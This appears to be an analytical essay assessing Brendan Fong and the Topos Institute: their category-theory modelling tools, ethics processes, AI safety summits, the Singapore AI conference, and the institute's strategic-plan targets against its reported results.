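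That difference points to the main objection to Fong's argument, which is that a model may omit something that matters. If a grid model treats the gas supply as constant, an AI's plan could pass every test, with a correct proof, and still lead to blackouts when a severe frost stops the gas wells. Compositional modelling makes it easier to attach a model of the gas network, but someone must first realise that it is needed.

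Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine them carefully. She wants tools that show people hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and monitors that compare a running system with its model. Those would help, but a monitor can detect a factor missing from the model only after it starts to affect something the monitor measures. In a power grid, that may leave very little time to respond. Fong's method would still be better than trusting an AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, provided officials do not mistake a proof about the model for a proof about the grid.

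### Who uses the tools

The institute's published plans called for a best-practice software tool by mid-2023 and a hundred weekly users by mid-2026. It appears to have missed the first target, and there is little evidence that it met the second. According to Wolchover, StockFlow had not yet spread among epidemiologists as of March 2026. Neither her article nor CatColab's January release notes give a user count.

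The release notes show how young the product was six months before the second deadline. Until shortly before then, CatColab created a new blank document every time someone opened it, and users could not delete any. The developers wrote that the software was now ready for them to "start having serious conversations with experts from different disciplines" about what those experts need. A hundred weekly users is a modest target, and a few university courses could supply them. But a team just beginning to ask specialists what they need probably does not have many of them as regular users.

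Climate science is a harder case. Mathematicians blame the difficulty of switching, but Wolchover quotes no climate modellers, who might give other reasons, such as doubt that the new methods would improve their forecasts.

Fong told FreakTakes that some collaborations with scientists struggled because the scientists wanted to tailor the work too closely to their own field. He wants a general tool, but specialists usually want one made for the problem they are trying to solve. Software that works moderately well in every field may lose out in each one to a program built only for that field.

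Applied category theorists reply that the benefits will come later, as systems grow more connected and AI takes a larger part in running them. They also argue that more rigorous climate models would be easier to extend with new information. Language models may strengthen their case. If an AI can draft a formal model in an afternoon and a type checker can catch its mistakes, the initial work that puts modellers off should shrink. But the same AI could also make the old software easier to patch, which would weaken the reason to switch.

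Osgood has found a way around the switching cost by teaching StockFlow to his students, who have no old models to give up.

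## Fong's stated aims and the institute's record against them

In *So, what's the plan?*, a Topos Institute blog post of 15 March 2022, Fong explained how the institute hopes to improve the world. He called the reasoning an emerging "theory of change", meaning an account of how an organisation's daily work should lead to wider results. The post introduced the institute's strategic plan for 2021–2024, which the staff had drafted and redrafted over six months.

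Fong argues that information technology has reshaped society in two decades, and he expects new technology to go on doing so. In his view, powerful technology depends on deep understanding, which people express in mathematics and refine through experiment. People now rely on connected systems such as the internet, AI infrastructure and the climate, so he wants a mathematics of systems that explains interaction, communication, and how parts relate to wholes. He also holds that values must guide the whole effort, from the choice of research questions onward, and that researchers must change course if they foresee harm.

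### From mathematics to technology

Few people would dispute that technology changes society, but the claim that powerful technology depends on mathematics is easier to dispute, because the technology sometimes comes first. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and AI companies have built very capable language models without a theory that explains why they work so well.

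In the summary of the institute's 2021 summit on AI safety, Hirsh accepts that someone might build general-purpose AI without solid mathematical foundations, but thinks it highly unlikely that such AI would lead to human flourishing. This is a better version of Fong's argument, because theory may be necessary for making a technology safe even if it isn't needed to make it powerful.

Even if connected systems need their own mathematics, it doesn't have to be category theory. Control engineers, statisticians and economists already have theories of feedback, networks and strategic behaviour, with long records of practical use. The particular promise of category theory is that it could connect models from different fields, as StockFlow does in epidemiology, but climate scientists have not adopted it. In March 2026 Fong reposted on the institute's blog, without rebuttal, a passage in which Wolchover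 writes that "time will tell" whether the approach will help humanity or the planet.

### When others control the use

The weakest step is the one from better mathematics to public benefit. Because the institute shares its work openly, other people decide how to use it. The organisations with the most data have the most to gain from methods for joining data, and few of them are charities. An advertiser, for example, can use the method that reconciles two scientists' ideas of water to match its customers with a data broker's records of where they have been.

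Arciniegas and Fong (2022), in *Strategies for ethically oriented pursuit of research and technology*, asked how the institute could guard against effects like the misinformation and polarisation that social media have spread. They described the path from theoretical mathematics to its effects on society as "long and difficult to understand, let alone predict". If they are right, choosing research questions carefully gives the staff only weak control over how their work affects society.

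The same essay contains a partial answer from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because investment and habit soon fix the early choices in place. The institute applies this idea to its own software in its *Topos Strategic Plan* for 2025–2028. It promises that users will control their data and be able to extend the software, and it rules out targeted advertising and arrangements that lock customers into one supplier.

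Those promises can protect only people who use the institute's tools, not people whose data pass through other software built on the same mathematics. Fong's theory therefore needs wide adoption as well as good theorems, and so far the institute has the least to show on adoption.

### Agreement as the test of a model

In the Topos Institute's *All models are wrong, but…* (June 2022), Fong proposed judging mathematical models by how well they extrapolate to new data. The title comes from the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. Box's example was the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature accurately enough for precise engineering, though real gases depart from it.

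Fong used a different standard, which he took from work on epidemics by Osgood, Patterson and others. By this standard, a good model helps people with different interests agree on the likely consequences of their actions. A forecast of deaths can therefore be excellent because it turns out wrong, if people see it and act to prevent those deaths.

The epidemic model of a town of 1,000 people, described earlier, shows the strength and limits of this idea. At the rates used there and without the vaccine, about 940 people eventually catch the disease. Suppose everyone responds to this forecast by halving their contacts from the start, and only 590 catch it. Running the model again with half the contacts also gives about 590, so the model described the disease correctly, and the first forecast failed only because people acted on it. If 300 people had caught the disease, halved contacts would not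 explain the gap, and the model itself would be wrong.

Fong accepts that fit to data is an important measure of quality, but ultimately wants to judge the institute's mathematics and tools by how people interact with them. That standard cannot replace testing against data. He recommends familiar terms such as "susceptible" in place of bare symbols, diagrams that are themselves the formal model, and separate parts that each expert can check. He also acknowledges that precise models tend to be complicated, which makes them harder for officials and the public to trust.

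People can agree on a false model, though, and a clear diagram may make that easier. To meet Fong's standard, the institute would have to show that groups make better decisions with its tools than without them, and Fong cites no such comparison.

### Who takes part

Fong wants the public to help shape technology. In the Topos Institute's October 2022 post *Ethics, Technology, and Embracing the 21st Century*, he described a discussion that Khan had hosted at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with Lord Rees, an astronomer and former president of the society. Rees argues that scientists must promote beneficial uses of their work and warn of the dangers. Fong hoped to build Topos as an answer to Rees's call, and wrote that scientists must invite the public into their work and the questions they ask. The 50 guests at the discussion were leaders from business, industry,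 government and academia, a narrow section of the public.

The institute's videos reach many more people. In the institute's *Who is category theory for?* (November 2022), Fong reported that tens of thousands of people watched them each month, but he worried about who was watching. YouTube's recommendations had brought in 82% of the traffic to a new introduction to category theory, and YouTube classed all of that video's viewers as male. In August, before the video came out, it had classed about 80% of the channel's viewers as male. Fong warned that YouTube mostly guesses viewers' gender and may be wrong, and he thought the platform still reached more women in total than the institute could without it.

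Fong concluded from this that society needs more accountable AI, which requires more transparent machine learning, and that new mathematics such as the institute's work on connected intelligence is "essential for this". He gave no argument for that last claim in the post. Spivak had said in 2021 that the theory of polynomial functors covers how neural networks learn, but a general description of learning does not explain why a particular network shows a video to men. Even a method that could explain it would help only if YouTube chose to use it. Fong also wrote that mathematics alone could not solve the problem, and he called for changes in teaching and public awareness.

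Fong stated his purpose most broadly in an interview with Mozilla, where he said he wanted a mathematical culture whose goal goes beyond proving theorems to "creating a society that's more caring". This is more a motive than a testable aim, but the institute's strategic plans give more concrete aims to check.

### The search for an ethics process

Arciniegas and Fong compared three common ways for researchers to handle ethics:

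- A checklist is quick and suits early projects, but people can tick the boxes without thinking, and it offers no remedy for a problem.
- Core principles put an organisation's values in writing. Without rules for enforcing them they can become "ethics washing", and a principle such as privacy can protect criminals in some applications.
- A review board, like one at Stanford that researchers must satisfy before they receive certain funding, is hard to evade. It also takes time and needs a project with a clear scope, which basic mathematics often lacks.

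Arciniegas and Fong proposed a fourth approach, "parallel synthesis", in which the institute would employ someone to study how mathematical theory turns into practical tools while the research is still under way. This person would probably be a mathematician and need not be an ethicist. The job would include talking to category theorists and the people who use their work, and studying the history of earlier applications. What the person learned could change the research before a technology attracted users. They admitted that nobody had tried this and that the salary would otherwise pay for a researcher.

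The proposal fits the institute's problem better than the other three because it starts from how little anyone knows about where a theorem will lead. The institute later designed a somewhat different job. According to Topos Institute's *Research ethics*, its first staff research ethicist would bring knowledge of the history, sociology and anthropology of technology into the research team. A historian or sociologist is more likely than a mathematician to notice who would suffer from a new use of a theorem, though a mathematician might spot the use sooner. The institute also says it considers social impact when it selects projects and links even its most basic research to practical problems such as infectious disease.

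### What Fong has said about AI risk

Fong has written about AI risk only occasionally. In March 2022 he named "safe AI" and climate change as global problems that the institute's tools might help solve. His fullest statement came in Topos Institute's *SCAI* on 2 February 2024. In it he hoped that technology would help people discover medicines and materials, understand their communities and run shared enterprises more responsively. He also warned that AI could displace workers, entrench inequality, damage the environment, cause industrial accidents that "cost countless lives", and perhaps do irreparable harm to humanity.

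In March 2025, in FreakTakes' *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN*, Fong discussed catastrophic risk mainly through the example of AI that helps run a power grid. In these statements, he does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen, take a position on slowing AI development, or say whether he expects AI systems to pursue goals of their own. The harms he describes could all come from bad design, careless deployment or misuse.

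Spivak's views are more unusual, and they are not Fong's. In *Cultivating Strategies* (2021), Spivak described AI as something that runs through human activity and forms a collective intelligence, rather than a single superintelligent machine. He thought this could still be quite dangerous, but he wrote, "I don't want to control AI", and hoped that an "elegant" general AI, if it came first, would outcompete AI built for control. He also thought the human form mattered less to the future than consciousness did. Fong's proposal for the power grid relies heavily on control. Spivak now works on the ARIA project that develops theory for such safeguards, so he may have changed his mind or see no conflict.

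### Meetings with AI safety researchers

Spivak gave that talk at the May 2021 summit "Finding the Right Abstractions". He organised the summit with Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) compares category theory and AI safety to a hammer and a nail. Category theorists had tools for building flexible abstractions, and many safety researchers felt they needed better abstractions for intelligence and agency. The participants met online two mornings a week for three weeks.

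One of the clearest examples came from Garrabrant, on the safety side. Two coin flips have four possible outcomes. Knowing how each coin landed identifies the outcome, and so does knowing how the first coin landed and whether the two match. The usual mathematics of cause and effect starts from a fixed list of variables. Garrabrant's "finite factored sets" make the choice of variables part of the mathematics, and researchers can still use them to prove some causal relationships from statistical data.

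The conversations went less smoothly. Hirsh, the summit's recorder and a category theorist, noticed that when safety researchers posed a problem, category theorists often questioned its central concept. If someone wanted to control AI, for example, a category theorist might ask whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why the safety researchers might feel heckled. Hirsh did not hear the category theorists then offer tools for the original problem, and suggested a further summit to test whether any of the new abstractions were good for the job.

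The institute held a second meeting in early 2023, despite giving up its FTX grant. Twenty-four researchers attended, mainly from the same two fields. In *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) attributed the workshop's success to professional organisers, clear goals and daily group discussions of the research. They also valued how mathematics settles some arguments, because a structure either satisfies a definition or doesn't. Their post covers how to run a workshop and reports no new result in AI safety.

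The meetings may have had a slower effect. In the first summit's introductory material, Tallinn and Dalrymple discussed where category theory might help with AI safety. Dalrymple later started ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and David Jaz Myers, who lectured at the summit, leads the institute's project there. Tallinn was already a donor to the institute, so these people might well have worked together without the summit.

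### The Singapore conference

Fong's largest public role in AI came in December 2023, when he and Shaowei Lin, the institute's director of research, helped direct the first Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good. The institute ran it with Singapore's government. In her opening remarks, Minister Josephine Teo thanked Khan and Fong for their "intellectual rigour" in shaping the programme.

The 42 delegates included academics, government representatives and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. Over three days they cut 170 proposed questions to 12 and wrote a 74-page report. For each question they had to state their assumptions, explain why it mattered and describe what progress would look like. Fong wanted them to agree on which problems were important before anyone argued for a solution. He compared the method to the institute's modelling software, because people with different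 views built a structured document together and could all see the whole.

SCAI's *List of Questions* includes how to make AI reliable and govern it, how to share data across borders, how to use AI for important scientific problems, and how to elicit the values that AI should follow and put them into practice. In the background to the question about values, the delegates warned that aligning AI with its users' intentions is a "double-edged sword", because some users are malicious. Malicious users are also a problem for Fong's hopes for open mathematics.

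The questions are poor evidence of Fong's own opinions because, according to the foreword (SCAI, 2023), they do not necessarily represent the views of the organisers or individual delegates. The conference does show that a small mathematics institute could persuade a government and leading AI companies to spend three days using its format. According to Topos Institute, four members of the UN's advisory board on AI attended, and used the report at the board's first meeting in New York that week. But broad questions such as how to govern AI were already familiar in 2023, and delegates can agree on such questions far more easily than on answers.

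### Targets for 2021 to 2024

In its first strategic plan, the institute aimed to double its number of papers every year, starting from 10, and its number of talks, starting from 20. The last column below comes from the tax filing for the fiscal year ending in September 2024.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Reported for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | More than 17 articles |
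| Talks | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 15 public-facing talks |

Topos Institute's filing counts only public-facing talks, which probably leaves out many academic seminars, so comparing its 15 talks with the plan's 160 exaggerates the shortfall. The gap in papers is harder to explain by differences in counting, because the institute would have met its target only if it had left more than three-quarters of its papers out of the filing.

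The target of 80 papers was unrealistic. It would have required more than four from each of the 19 employees listed in the filing, some of whom did no research. The plan also called for two campuses of 20 to 30 staff, more than the institute had. The filing's count covers everyone who received an American wage statement in 2023, including anyone who left during the year, but probably not people on a British payroll.

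The plan also set goals for the board, an audit committee, an ethics team, women in senior leadership, trainees and audience. The institute made the most progress on formal oversight. It has an audit committee, and its American board grew from three members to five. It got only as far as designing one job for the ethics team.

The institute's 2024 filing lists seven directors, officers and highest-paid employees, all of them men. The filing does not name every senior manager, but a board with no women is a failing for an institute whose chief executive has written about making mathematics more inclusive.

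For trainees, the institute reports supporting Women in Logic and the Adjoint School, a summer research school in applied category theory. Its audience is large for such an abstract subject. By the end of 2024, its YouTube channel had more than 12,500 subscribers and 500 videos. The institute also published a free online textbook, *Relational Thinking*, that year.

### What changed in the 2025–2028 plan

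The new plan keeps the basic structure of the old one, with four parts of equal weight covering mathematics, tools, public benefit and the health of the institute. The researchers are still meant to study communication and cooperation, but the third subject is now "collective sense-making" instead of "integrated cognition".

The institute has dropped its yearly targets for papers and talks. It now promises excellent research in leading open-access journals and wants outside experts to validate its choice of projects. The change fits Fong's view that publications are only a means to an end. That view is sensible for an institute that builds software, but it is also convenient after missing a publication target so badly. The main numerical commitments left are a target for weekly users of a tool and a promise to show that the tools help with large problems in at least two fields.

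On ethics, the 2022 post promised "anticipation and analysis" of the effects of new technology, along with public engagement. The new plan puts more weight on direct public service and on reflection during research. It relies mainly on the institute's relationships with communities such as public health workers to check whether the research serves society. This is more realistic than trying to predict the uses of a theorem. But partners who chose to work with the institute are likely to judge it favorably, so the plan's separate promise to seek outside evaluation of the institute's social impact matters more.

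Fong named safe AI as a goal in 2022, but it does not appear in the new plan. The nearest phrase is "risks from emerging technologies", the last item in a list that also includes public health, climate change, scientific discovery, and inequality and poverty. The institute gives no reason for the change. It still works on AI safety, through research funded by ARIA's programme. The broader phrase may be meant to cover other dangers, such as those from biotechnology, but it also makes it harder to hold the institute to a particular aim on AI.
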